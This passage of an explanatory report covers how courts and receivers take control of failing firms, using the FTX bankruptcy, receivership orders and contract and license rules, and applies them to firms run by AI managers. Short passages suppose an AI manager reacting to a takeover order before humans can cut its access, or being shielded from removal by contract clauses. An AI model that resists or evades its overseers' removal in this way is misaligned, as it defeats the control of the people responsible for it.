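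A judge can hold people who disobey a court order in contempt, fining them for each day they refuse to comply or jailing them until they do. Under the Nevada order, the receiver could report a refusal in a sworn statement and ask for a contempt ruling. But judges do not normally jail people for failing to do the impossible, so an owner who never had the passwords has a good defense.

### The first 72 hours

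Suppose a judge signs an order like Nevada's for the catering company on a Tuesday morning, with wages due on Friday.

1. Service comes first. The receiver's team emails the order to the bank and the card processor just before handing the manager a copy, because advance warning would give the manager time to move money.
2. The bank blocks the manager's access. The receiver opens a new account and has the $60,000 transferred to it.
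3. At the kitchen, the receiver changes the locks and alarm codes and checks that nobody leaves with equipment or records. Police or federal marshals can help if the manager resists.
4. A technician changes the passwords for email, bookings and accounts, cuts off remote access and copies the data. The Nevada order also required people to switch off any company computers kept elsewhere until the receiver's team could copy them.
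5. On Wednesday the receiver turns to payroll. Wages that staff have already earned are older than the order, so the receiver asks the judge for permission to pay them on Friday.
6. The receiver calls the insurer to check that the kitchen and vans are still covered, and buys new insurance if they are not.

By Friday the bank owes its sworn statement. The filings in other districts are due a week later.

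This sequence assumes a manager who needs minutes or hours to react. An AI manager could respond in seconds, and an order emailed to the company's general inbox might reach the software before any human read it. The receiver would have to cut off the AI's access to the bank and the company's systems at the same moment. Switching off the AI's computers could halt the business and erase information held only in working memory, so the technician should copy that information first.

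### When the manager is software

Some clauses change legal rights whether or not the old manager obeys. Once the judge signs the order, it dismisses the directors and transfers their powers. Anyone who filed for bankruptcy on an AI manager's instructions would face the same objection as Fawn Weaver. Other clauses rely on banks and other outsiders, who have their own reasons to obey.

When the old manager is an AI, the hardest clauses to enforce are those that need its help. These require it to reveal assets held in other names, answer questions under oath, bring money back from abroad, and leave the business alone. Software cannot be jailed and has no money of its own to pay a fine, and a fine on the company would come out of the property that the receiver is trying to save. Rule 65 mentions "agents", which is also the industry's name for many AI systems, but this does not help much because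 the rule concerns persons who can receive notice and face contempt. There is no reported case in which a court held software in contempt.

The order therefore has to bind the people and companies the software depends on. These include the model provider, which runs the underlying AI model and sells access to it, and the domain registrar, which manages the firm's web address.

| Who | What the order could require | Weakness in the usual wording |
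|---|---|---|
| Owners and directors | Surrender passwords, answer questions under oath, stop using the system for the firm | They may not have the passwords or the answers |
| Banks and payment processors | Block the software's access, report balances, pay the receiver | Little, since orders routinely cover them |
| Cloud host | Preserve data, give the receiver the administrator's account, keep the servers running if paid | StraightPath's duty to maintain service covered power, water, telephone and waste, but not hosting |
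| Model provider | Cancel old access keys, keep records, run or suspend the model as the receiver instructs | Nevada's "Electronic Data Host" may not include a company that runs a model but stores nothing |
| Domain registrar | Lock the web address and transfer control of it to the receiver | Neither order names registrars |

A model provider would probably start as a bystander, and Rule 65 does not bind a bystander merely because it knows about an order. The provider would have a weaker claim to be a bystander if it received the order and kept running the AI manager that the judge had removed. It is safer to name the provider in the order and also rely on the All Writs Act, although the provider could object that its duties were too burdensome.

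Some firms will have no model provider for the order to name, because anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own computers. The order would then have to bind whoever owns or houses the computers. If the computers are abroad, an American judge may be able to bind only the domestic banks, customers and suppliers that the software still needs.

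## FTX under a new chief executive

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave John J. Ray III control of the company by signing a document before dawn on November 11, 2022. Ray then put FTX into bankruptcy, where it became a debtor in possession with him in charge. The Delaware bankruptcy court supervised Ray but did not appoint him, though people often assume it did.

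FTX let customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also owned 90 percent of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that could borrow customers' money from the exchange with no effective limit. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. The takeover that followed is relevant to AI-run firms because much of the property was digital and few people knew where it all was.

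### The handover

*Supplemental Declaration of Andrew G. Dietderich* (Dietderich, 2023) is the fullest account of the handover. Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that prepared the bankruptcy, gave it under oath. He was answering critics who wanted the court to keep his firm off the case, so he had an interest in how his account sounded.

On the morning of November 8, Can Sun, the top lawyer at FTX's international business, told Dietderich that the business could not cover what it owed customers. Dietderich advised finding an outside manager in case of bankruptcy. His firm considered four candidates. Two were unavailable, and the firm sent the names of the other two to Sun and to Ryne Miller, the top lawyer at the American exchange, FTX US. One was Ray, who had managed several large corporate failures, including Enron's. Sun resigned that night.

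Two days later Bankman-Fried spent about two hours on a video call about bankruptcy with his father, a law professor, and three lawyers of his own. At 8:04 that evening Dietderich sent those lawyers a draft called the Omnibus Corporate Authority. The group had more than 100 companies, and Dietderich thought there was no time to hold a board meeting for each, so the draft made Ray chief executive of all of them, gave him all of Bankman-Fried's corporate authority, and let him decide whether to file for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried could do this with one signature because he controlled every part of the group. His stakes in its main companies ranged from about 53 to 90 percent (Ray, 2022, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*).

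Bankman-Fried's lawyers did not know Ray and asked for someone else. Miller and another FTX lawyer, Tim Wilson, refused. One of Bankman-Fried's lawyers also worried that an American bankruptcy would bring him more questions from American authorities. Dietderich answered that an officer with duties to the companies should not consider that. Around 1 a.m., Dietderich learned that FTX's Australian subsidiaries had started their own insolvency proceedings, and he feared that other subsidiaries would do the same as offices opened around the world. Several executives were asking Bankman-Fried to sign. His lawyers finally agreed to recommend signing if Stephen Neal, a prominent lawyer, became chairman of the board.

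The signed copy arrived at 4:24 a.m., eight hours and twenty minutes after the draft went out, and the bankruptcy filings began around 7:30. Neal turned out to be unable to serve.

Bankman-Fried has said that Sullivan & Cromwell put him under extreme pressure to file. Dietderich called this false, noting that Bankman-Fried had lawyers advising him and that Ray made the decision to file. Bankman-Fried also said publicly that he had tried to take the signature back. Dietderich said that neither Bankman-Fried nor his lawyers ever told him this.

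### The first night

By morning Ray had every legal power that Bankman-Fried could sign over to him. But anyone who has the private keys, the secret codes that authorize transfers, can move cryptocurrency without legal authority, and that night someone transferred coins out of FTX.

Fortune (2022) reported that about $662 million in tokens had flowed out of FTX within 24 hours. Not all of that was theft. Miller said that FTX had begun moving assets into cold storage (wallets with no internet connection) after the bankruptcy filing, and had sped up when it saw unauthorized transactions. Six days after the filing, Ray put the unauthorized transfers at $372 million or more. The figure had risen to about $432 million by April 2023, when his team published its first investigative report, covered in Kitco News' *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023).

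FTX hired BitGo, a company that stores cryptocurrency for others, within hours of the filing. By November 16 BitGo had $740 million of FTX's coins in cold storage in South Dakota, according to court filings that Fortune (2022) described. Ray credits the companies as a group with starting the rescue and does not name the people who made the first transfers. Thieves had taken about a third of the coins that his team had secured or reported stolen by November 17.

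Some observers blamed the new management for the theft. The economist Frances Coppola told Fortune (2022) that managers apparently "didn’t act fast enough", though she added that the episode showed how complex the situation was. Evidence now suggests that outsiders were responsible, although many people had suspected an insider. In January 2024 American prosecutors charged three people with stealing more than $400 million in a SIM-swapping attack, in which a criminal gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number to the criminal's phone and so receives the victim's login codes. The government did not name the victim, but Krebs on Security (2024) found every sign that it was FTX. The attackers impersonated one of FTX's few senior women, according to Fortune (2024), citing an FBI affidavit and cybersecurity experts.

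Even a well-drafted takeover order would not have stopped these thieves, because they were outsiders who didn't depend on a bank or employee that might have obeyed a judge. The only reliable defense was to move the coins to new wallets with new keys. Ray became chief executive before dawn on Friday and the theft came that night, so his team had most of a day to move the coins, but they would have needed to know where the coins were.

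### What Ray found

Ray filed his declaration on November 17. He wrote that in forty years of legal and restructuring work he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts or of the people who could sign for them. It had no accounting department and could not produce a complete list of its employees. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted messages automatically, and encouraged employees to do the same.

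The controls on cryptocurrency were worse. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang controlled access to the main businesses' digital assets. FTX used an unsecured group email account as the most powerful login to its confidential keys and sensitive data. The company did not check its records against its actual holdings each day.

The old balance sheets were of little help. One showed $13.46 billion in assets at Alameda in September 2022, but that included $4.1 billion in loans to related parties, including $1 billion to Bankman-Fried. Ray said he had no confidence in the figures, and he rebuilt the accounts of Alameda and the group's venture funds from cash records, transaction by transaction.

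Cash was easier to protect than cryptocurrency because banks could freeze withdrawals. Ray's team told the banks that might hold FTX's money to do this and not to take instructions from Bankman-Fried. The team estimated that the group had $564 million in cash on the day of the filing. Only $170 million of this belonged to companies in the bankruptcy. Most of the rest was at LedgerX, a regulated and apparently solvent subsidiary that Ray had left out of the filing.

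Ray still did not control other property. Somebody without authority had created about $300 million worth of FTT, FTX's own token, after the bankruptcy filing. The founders had not identified every wallet that might hold company assets. Outsiders were trying to break into the systems that held customer data, so Ray could not safely open those systems to list the fifty largest creditors.

Those systems also depended on suppliers, some of whom were unpaid. *Declaration of Edgar W. Mosley II in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Mosley, 2022) supported a request to pay certain essential suppliers up to $9.3 million immediately, although in bankruptcy they would normally have to wait with other creditors. Mosley warned that without the payments, FTX could face security risks or lose data. His firm, Alvarez & Marsal, had been working since November 9 but still could not identify all the essential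 suppliers. He thought FTX probably had more than a million creditors.

By December 13 the team had secured more than $1 billion in digital assets, Ray told a congressional committee (*Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, 2022). In January 2023 FTX's lawyers announced they had located more than $5 billion in cash, cryptocurrency and securities that they could readily sell. Finding most of the money took about two months, even though legal control had changed hands overnight.

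### A rival takeover in the Bahamas

A court did appoint outsiders at one FTX company, FTX Digital Markets. This Bahamian subsidiary provided services to the international exchange and employed some of its executives. On November 10, the day before Ray took over, the Bahamian securities regulator froze the subsidiary's assets. Court orders of November 10 and 14 appointed Brian Simms and two colleagues as provisional liquidators, to take control while the court decided whether to wind the company up (Simms 2024).

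Both sides now had a claim to the same business. Simms asked a federal court in New York to recognize the Bahamian case under Chapter 15, the part of American bankruptcy law that deals with foreign proceedings. Ray's lawyers asked to move that request to Delaware, arguing that having two American courts handle related companies "simply makes no sense". They also said they had credible evidence that the Bahamian government had directed people to enter FTX's systems and take digital assets after the bankruptcy began, according to ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’*. That would have violated the automatic stay. The Bahamian regulator acknowledged ordering assets moved to a wallet it controlled and said it did so to protect customers and creditors.

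Under American law, the automatic stay applies worldwide. Mosley was concerned that many foreign suppliers and officials did not know American bankruptcy law and might ignore the stay. He asked the Delaware court to spell out the stay in an order that FTX could show them.

The two sides agreed to cooperate in January 2023 and reached a broader settlement that December, which let customers of the international exchange choose which case to claim in. *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Joint Official Liquidators* (Cambridge, 2024) lists the approvals of the settlement and of the method for estimating claims, which is often disputed. Payments in the two cases are now made at the same time. FTX Digital Markets' *Notice of Distribution Record Date for the next Distribution* (2026) gives July 31 as the expected payment date, the same day as the American estate's.

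Bankman-Fried could not sign over to Ray a company that a Bahamian court had already placed under someone else's control. A receiver for an AI-run firm with foreign subsidiaries could likewise find that a foreign court had already appointed someone else to run one of them. Even a receiver who was appointed first might spend a year negotiating with the foreign appointee.

### Why the exchange stayed closed

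Ray's declaration left open what would happen to the business. He meant to preserve licensed subsidiaries that had going-concern value, and he spoke of "eventual reorganization or sale". During 2023 both Ray's team and the Bahamian liquidators considered reviving the exchange. The liquidators were still exploring a "platform reorganisation" in May, according to their report (Cambridge, 2023).

In January 2024 Dietderich told the bankruptcy court that FTX would not restart. No buyer or investor was willing to put up enough money to rebuild it. The exchange had lost customers' deposits, its software had helped conceal the loss, and a new owner would have needed new systems and licenses before anyone would trust it with money. Unlike a bankrupt railroad, which still had its track and passengers who needed to travel, FTX had customers who could open an account with a competitor in minutes, so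 a human manager had little going-concern value left to save.

Ray's team instead sold FTX's businesses separately. LedgerX, the American derivatives business, sold for about $50 million in 2023. In 2024 the estate sold FTX Europe back to its founders for about $33 million, a tenth of what FTX had paid for it, and the Japanese exchange bitFlyer bought FTX Japan. Ray had warned Congress that FTX had spent about $5 billion on businesses and investments in 2021 and 2022, and that many of them might be worth only a fraction of what it had paid.

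The main exception was FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic. FTX had paid $500 million for the shares, and the estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The $117.6 billion figure assumes that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and ignores dilution from shares issued since the sale. The estate owed money to creditors, most of whom had already waited more than a year. If it had kept the shares and their price had fallen, customers would have suffered the loss, though some critics see the sale as an enormous mistake.

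### What creditors received

Judge John Dorsey confirmed FTX's plan in October 2024, almost two years after the filing, and it took effect on January 3, 2025. The plan was to liquidate FTX through a trust that collects what remains, pays the creditors and closes. The estate expected to have between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion to distribute to everyone with a claim, including government agencies.

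Payments to creditors began in February 2025 with about $1.2 billion, according to ValueTheMarkets' *FTX Provides Update on Creditor Distributions and Restructuring Process*. The third payment, announced in CryptoSlate's *FTX creditors to receive next round of payouts by Sept 30*, was scheduled for about September 30 that year. FTX (2026) announced the fifth in July 2026.

| Payment | Approximate amount |
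|---|---|
| February 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| May 2025 | More than $5 billion |
| September 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $900 million |

The first four payments came to nearly $10 billion, according to The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth wave* (2026), so the fifth brings the total to nearly $11 billion. Customers of both the international and the American exchange have now received 105 percent of their approved claims, Unchained reports. Lenders and other ordinary creditors have received 103 percent, and people with the smallest claims have received 120 percent. The amount above 100 percent is interest for the delay.

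More money may follow. The estate keeps a reserve for claims it disputes, and in 2026 it proposed cutting this reserve from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. The estate is also pursuing clawbacks, which are lawsuits to recover property that left the firm before the takeover. The largest seeks $1.76 billion that FTX paid to its rival Binance. In July 2026 a Delaware judge trimmed the case but let it continue, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*. Fenwick & West, once the main outside law firm for FTX US, agreed in May to pay $54 million to settle claims that it had helped enable the fraud, according to The Block.

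Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for the fraud, told the U.S. Supreme Court in a September 2026 petition that he had surrendered assets to repay customers. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), this is separate from the estate's payments. The $11.02 billion forfeiture is part of his criminal sentence.

### Claims at November 2022 prices

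The 105 percent recovery is less complete than it sounds because bankruptcy law fixes the dollar value of a claim on the day of the filing. FTX filed on November 11, 2022, when the crypto market was close to its bottom, partly because of FTX's own collapse.

The plan valued one bitcoin at $16,871. At a 105 percent recovery, a customer with one bitcoin on the exchange would get about $17,700. Bitcoin was trading near $98,000 when the plan took effect, so that would have bought less than a fifth of a coin. A customer who had left $16,871 at FTX in dollars lost only the use of the money for a few years.

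Many customers argued that the coins had always belonged to them and that FTX should return coins, not dollars. On January 31, 2024, Judge Dorsey refused to value their claims at later prices because he found the statute clear. The estate also had a practical objection, because on the day of the filing the international exchange held only 0.1 percent of the bitcoin that its customers thought they had there. To return coins, the estate would have had to buy them at the later prices with money that also belonged to other creditors, including those who had kept dollars at FTX. The complaint has persisted, and The Block still mentioned it in July 2026.

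Fixed claims also explain much of the recovery, because the debts stayed at November 2022 prices while the estate's property rose in value. The Anthropic shares alone brought in $800 million more than they had cost, a gain equal to about 7 percent of everything paid out through July 2026. The estate also held tens of millions of solana, a cryptocurrency that traded near $16 at the filing and above $100 by the spring of 2024. It sold much of this at a discount because buyers could not resell the coins immediately. Ray's team deserves credit for finding this property and keeping it from being stolen, but it probably could not have repaid customers in full at the prices of the week it took over.

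A freeze that somehow reached the same coins and shares would have captured the same rise in prices. But someone would still have been needed to find unrecorded wallets, sue Binance, choose when to sell and work out who was owed what.

### The law firm, the examiner and the fees

Critics of the takeover focused on the close ties among its leaders. Miller had been a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell before joining FTX US. He helped bring in his old firm to prepare the bankruptcy, and the firm recommended Ray. Ray then supervised the firm's investigation of FTX's past, including the work of FTX's lawyers. Winter (2023), a creditor who wanted the court to reject the firm, called its earlier connections to FTX "legion". The U.S. trustee also objected.

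Dietderich answered that his firm had handled 20 matters for the group before the bankruptcy work, and that only three had brought in more than $1 million each. He estimated that FTX's fees were less than 1 percent of the firm's 2022 revenue. The firm had also reported problems at FTX US to federal authorities on November 9, before any bankruptcy filing. The court approved the firm in January 2023.

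The U.S. trustee also asked for an examiner, an independent person who investigates a bankrupt company but does not run it. Judge Dorsey refused. Mintz (2024), a law firm, explains that some courts in Delaware and New York had treated such appointments as optional, reasoning that creditors would be paying for a duplicate investigation. On January 19, 2024, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware reversed Dorsey's decision. Under the statute, the court "shall" appoint an examiner if the U.S. trustee or another party in the case asks for one and the company's unsecured debts, excluding trade debts and taxes, exceed $5 million. Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024) summarizes the ruling as "'Shall' means 'shall'" and identifies possible conflicts of interest at FTX's law firm as a notable subject for the examiner.

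The examiner, former federal prosecutor Robert Cleary, issued his first report in May 2024. He largely accepted the investigations by Ray's team but recommended a closer look at some subjects, including Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier advice on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood. In his second report, that September, he did not find that the law firm had taken part in the fraud.

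For a creditor of an AI-run firm, this ruling may be more useful than the rules on trustees, because the creditor can get an examiner just by asking, provided the firm owes enough debt. Examiners cannot dismiss a software manager, but they could study its records and give creditors the evidence they need to ask for a trustee.

Fees attracted the most lasting criticism. By early 2025, lawyers, accountants and other advisers had cost the estate nearly $1 billion, or about $1 for every $11 that creditors had received by July 2026. Defenders of the fees can point to the number of companies involved, the missing records and the size of the recovery, but creditors still paid for work that ordinary bookkeeping at FTX would have made unnecessary.

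Another dispute concerned FTX US. Bankman-Fried said it was solvent and should have stayed out of bankruptcy. Ray answered that it had never operated independently of the international exchange, and that without bankruptcy protection its customers would have rushed to withdraw before his team could find its assets. The wait hurt customers who might otherwise have had their coins back within days. But if Ray was right about the accounts, those who withdrew first would have been paid at the expense of the rest.

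### How fast, and with whose help

Ray gained control of FTX in stages. He had legal authority eight hours and twenty minutes after the first draft. The remaining employees were following his instructions within days, and BitGo had $740 million in safe storage by the sixth day. That day, FTX was still arranging who could sign for some of its bank accounts, and Ray could not yet safely open the customer data. By the stricter measure of *time to control*, which requires practical control as well as legal authority, the takeover therefore took more than six days.

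The quick handover depended on people who chose to help. Sun revealed the shortfall before he resigned. Miller and Wilson insisted on Ray, and colleagues urged Bankman-Fried to sign over control. His own lawyers also recommended it, and he had good reason to fear prosecution. If he had refused, creditors could have tried to force the companies into bankruptcy, but he might have stayed in charge while a court considered the request. Ray later thanked a core group of employees for "extraordinary efforts". He believed many of them had not known about the missing money and had lost savings of their own.

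Cooperation was much weaker at the top. The founders did not identify all the wallets, and Ray told Congress that his team was tracing assets without help from those responsible. Yet Bankman-Fried had offered to assist and had tried several times to contact Ray and his lawyers, who did not reply directly. Ray preferred to get information from him through the formal investigation. This took longer but avoided relying on a man he suspected of embezzlement.

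An AI-run firm with a controlling human owner could change hands in the same way, overnight and without a judge, if somebody persuaded the owner to sign. If the firm had no owner, a takeover would have to begin in court because nobody could sign. Its new manager might also lack the loyal staff who gave Ray information at FTX. If the software ran the wallets and dealt with the suppliers, it could be the only source of that information, and the manager would have to decide how far to trust a system that a court had just removed. Complete logs of the system's payments and decisions would make that choice easier and, if the manager could open them, would provide far better information than Ray had when he took over from Bankman-Fried.

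## What happens to contracts, licences and customer data

A new manager could use good logs to find out which suppliers an AI-run firm depends on, but those suppliers may be free to leave. Whether they have to stay depends on the remedy the judge chose, the wording of each contract and, if the firm is bankrupt, section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code.

### One wedding under three remedies

One of the caterer's fourteen couples has paid a $4,000 deposit toward a $10,000 dinner and will pay the other $6,000 on the day. Food and staff will cost another $4,500, so cooking the dinner would leave the caterer $1,500 better off. If it cancels, the couple would have a claim for the deposit and for whatever extra a new caterer charges.

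If an asset freeze stops a catering company from buying the food for a wedding, a court is unlikely to excuse the missed dinner when the company's own manager provoked the freeze. The couple might also act before the wedding day, because customers with good reason to doubt that a company will perform can often demand reassurance and, if none comes, hire someone else.

In a dissolution, the company could easily cater a wedding booked for next month. A three-year contract to supply an office canteen would probably outlast the winding up, so the company would have to transfer it, usually with the customer's consent, or break it and face a claim for damages.

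A receiver or trustee who takes over a catering firm can cook a dinner it was booked for, collect the $6,000 fee and continue with other bookings, while dropping any that lose money. The rules for deciding which bookings to keep are much more detailed in bankruptcy than in a receivership.

### Section 365, step by step

A debtor in possession generally has the same powers that Section 365 gives "the trustee". Either gets time to decide what to do with each executory contract. Meanwhile, suppliers generally have to keep performing, and the firm pays for what it uses after the filing.

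A Chapter 7 trustee has 60 days to decide whether to keep most contracts. The law treats any the trustee hasn't kept by then as rejected, unless the judge has extended the deadline. In Chapter 11 the firm can usually wait until the judge confirms its reorganization plan, though a supplier can ask the judge for an earlier deadline. For a lease of business premises, such as the caterer's kitchen, the limit is 120 days, which the judge can extend by 90.

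To *assume* a contract is to keep all of it, with the judge's approval. The caterer can't keep its low rent and drop its duty to insure the kitchen. A firm that has fallen behind must also cure the default by paying what it owes, or show that it will do so promptly. It must compensate the other side for actual losses and show that it can perform in the future. Suppose the caterer owes $8,000 in rent, and its ordinary creditors can expect 20 cents on the dollar. If it assumes the lease, the landlord gets the full $8,000, while the butcher gets 20 cents for each dollar of old bills.

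*Assigning* a contract means transferring it to someone else, typically the buyer of the business. The firm must first assume the contract, with the same cure, and the buyer must show that it can perform. Section 365 overrides most clauses that forbid a transfer, so the landlord can't normally block a sale of the catering business just by refusing a new tenant.

To *reject* a contract is to stop performing it. The law treats this as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy filing, so the damages are added to the firm's old debts. If the caterer rejects a van lease and the leasing company loses $10,000, the rejection costs the caterer only $2,000 when old debts are paid at 20 cents on the dollar. Rejecting wedding contracts costs more, because people who paid deposits for personal purchases have priority over ordinary creditors for up to $3,800 each. Rejection doesn't take back rights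 the firm has already granted. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a clothing company could not end a partner's right to use its trademarks by rejecting the license.

### Clauses that end a contract because of bankruptcy

Many contracts contain an ipso facto clause, which lets one side end the contract if the other becomes insolvent, files for bankruptcy or comes under the control of a trustee or receiver. Once a bankruptcy case begins, section 365 generally makes these clauses unenforceable, because otherwise the filing would end many of the contracts it was meant to save.

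The bar has exceptions. A lender need not make a promised loan. Other parts of the Code let trading partners close out swaps and many securities and commodity contracts, so an AI-run trading firm could lose most of its open positions on the day it filed. The bar also doesn't protect contracts that the law forbids a firm to transfer without consent, including many licenses. And it doesn't revive a contract that a supplier properly ended before the filing.

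An AI-run firm's contracts might include a less familiar clause that ends the contract if a named AI system stops managing the business. A founder could put such clauses in every major contract to deter anyone from removing the software. The supplier would argue that section 365 does not apply, because the trigger is a change of manager, not insolvency, bankruptcy or the appointment of a trustee. A trustee could answer that appointing a trustee was itself the change of manager. No court is known to have ruled on the point, and the trustee's argument would be weaker if the board, rather than the trustee, had replaced the software.

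### What a receiver can do without the statute

An equity receiver has no equivalent of section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, but the common law gives the receiver a reasonable time to decide whether to take on a contract. The Supreme Court held this for leases in the *Humphreys* railroad case. If the receiver declines, the other party can claim damages from the receivership property.

Many commercial contracts let the other party terminate if a receiver is appointed, and no general rule overrides these "ipso facto" clauses outside bankruptcy. A receiver also usually cannot transfer a contract that forbids transfer, or make a supplier accept late payment once the supplier has a contractual right to terminate.

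A judge can use the appointing order to fill some of these gaps. The order can forbid suppliers who have notice of it from canceling without permission, at least for a while, though judges will probably hesitate to make an outsider keep selling on credit. Otherwise, the receiver has to persuade suppliers to stay. The caterer's receiver might offer the butcher cash on delivery and point out that the company will never pay its old bills if it closes. That should work with a butcher who wants the business, but not with a software company that has been looking for a way out of its contract.

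A receiver with authority to file for bankruptcy, which the Uncle Nearest order gave Phillip Young, can file to get the protection of section 365. Its bar on ipso facto clauses covers those triggered by the receiver's earlier appointment, but only if the supplier has not already ended the contract. A receiver who expects trouble from an essential supplier therefore has reason to file early.

### Licenses that need the owner's consent

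The owner of a patent or copyright can normally choose who uses it. Courts therefore treat a nonexclusive license, which lets the owner license others as well, as personal to the business that received it. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, cites decisions applying this rule to patents and copyrights, and similar decisions on trademarks.

Section 365(c)(1) applies the rule in bankruptcy. Unless the other side consents, a trustee may not "assume or assign" a contract if other law would excuse that side from dealing with anyone except the debtor or the debtor in possession. Taken literally, the word "or" means a firm that can't transfer a licence can't formally keep it either. Courts have taken three positions on this, which Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) sets out by region.

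The *hypothetical test* follows the statute's literal wording. The judge asks whether the law would let the owner refuse a transfer of the license to a stranger, even if nobody plans one. In *Catapult Entertainment* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states used this test to stop an online gaming company from keeping its patent licenses without the patent owner's consent. The courts whose rulings bind Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy, use it too.

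Under the *actual test*, the judge asks whether the firm really intends to transfer the contract. In *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), a maker of HIV tests held patent licenses from Institut Pasteur and planned to sell its shares to one of the institute's competitors. The appeals court in Boston let the company keep the licenses because the same corporation would still hold them. The appeals court that covers Texas also uses this test.

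The *Footstar test* depends on who is running the bankrupt firm. Footstar ran the shoe departments in Kmart stores, and Kmart wanted to end the arrangement. In 2005 a bankruptcy judge in New York reasoned that "trustee" in this provision means an actual trustee, who may neither assume nor assign the contract without the other side's consent. A debtor in possession may assume the contract, because doing so does not force the other side to deal with anyone new, but it may not assign it.

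The hypothetical test fits the statute's wording, but it can let a license owner veto a reorganization even when the owner would still be dealing with the same company. The actual test avoids that result by reading "or" as something closer to "and". The Footstar test stays closer to the wording than the actual test does, but it makes a firm's contracts depend on how its managers were replaced.

### One license, three answers

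Suppose the caterer had put an AI model in charge of its daily decisions and used a customized copy of the software under a nonexclusive copyright license. The caterer has filed for Chapter 11 and owes $6,000 in license fees. A human will now make the decisions but wants to keep the software for bookings and purchasing. The software's owner refuses to consent to anything because it charges new customers twice as much. A buyer would pay $150,000 for the business with the software and $70,000 without it.

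| What the company wants | Hypothetical test | Actual test | Footstar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debtor in possession keeps the license | Not without consent | Yes, after paying the $6,000 | Yes, after paying the $6,000 |
| A Chapter 11 trustee keeps the license | Not without consent | Probably, if the trustee plans no transfer | Not without consent |
| Either transfers the license to the buyer | Not without consent | Not without consent | Not without consent |

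Under the hypothetical test, the caterer may be able to keep using the software for part of the case without formally assuming the license. But the software's owner can ask the judge to lift the automatic stay so that it can end the license. Since the software adds $80,000 to the price of the business, the owner could demand much of that sum for its consent. Under the actual test, the owner loses most of this bargaining power as long as the caterer keeps the license itself. The owner might still object that a trustee is already a different party from the caterer.

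Under the Footstar test, whether the company keeps the license could depend on how it is taken over. If the board appoints a human chief executive, as FTX did with John J. Ray III, the company remains a debtor in possession and can keep the license. If creditors persuade the judge to appoint a trustee, the trustee needs the owner's consent to keep it, even if he or she has the same skills and plans as a new chief executive. Creditors of an AI-run firm in New York should therefore check its licenses before they ask for a trustee, and might do better to press the board for a new chief executive.

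The last row of the table is the same under every test, but a buyer can sometimes avoid the problem by acquiring the company's shares instead of its assets, as in the *Pasteur* case. The company then keeps the license. This doesn't help under the hypothetical test if the company still has to assume the license, and it may not help with licenses that treat a change of ownership as a transfer.

### The contracts an AI-run firm needs most

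Chafetz and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a company can depend on someone else's AI model. It may hold a version that it has adapted with its own data, while another company owns the original model. Or it may only send requests to a model that the provider runs, through a connection called an API. Bankruptcy does not enlarge the company's rights in either case. If the company has an adapted model, the new manager can take control of that version, though the licenses for the original model or the training data may forbid selling it. If the company has only API access, the manager has just its contract with the provider.

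Lawyers could argue about whether such a contract counts as a licence. A provider that wants to end the contract would describe it as permission to use protected software, which it may refuse to strangers. The firm would describe it as a standard service, sold on the same terms to anyone with a credit card, so the customer's identity hardly matters. The provider would have a stronger case if it screens its customers for misuse.

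| Contract | Main difficulty | What a new manager could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The provider may have a right to refuse a transfer | Ask for consent, or have the buyer open its own account |
| Cloud hosting | Unpaid bills, and software licenses bundled with the service | Pay the arrears, and copy the data before any dispute |
| Payment processing | The processor fears a wave of refunds, and may argue that its advances to the firm are a loan | Offer a larger reserve |
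| Licensed software | The law normally requires the owner's consent to a transfer | Buy consent, sell shares instead of assets, or replace the software |

Anyone can replace ordinary model access by opening a new account, but material the provider stores under the old account, such as an adapted version of the model or the model's record of past work, is harder to replace. A buyer who takes over the contract with the provider gets it on its existing terms. If the provider could end the contract on 30 days' notice before the bankruptcy, it can still do so after the sale.

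The software's output may also be hard to sell. According to Morgan Lewis, copyright may not protect AI-generated material without enough human authorship, and patents require a human inventor. Competitors may therefore be free to copy an AI-run firm's code and designs once they see them. Trade-secret law can still protect material that is valuable because it is secret, which gives a new manager another reason to cut off the old system's access quickly.

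### Character.AI: an AI company with human managers

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, is run by people, but its bankruptcy is useful here because so much of its value lies in licenses, cloud contracts, user data and skilled staff. Earlier cases offer little help. Morgan Lewis points out that the 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a company accused of exaggerating its AI, was mostly about alleged fraud and business failure.

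The company filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and remained in control as debtor in possession, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm or kill themselves.

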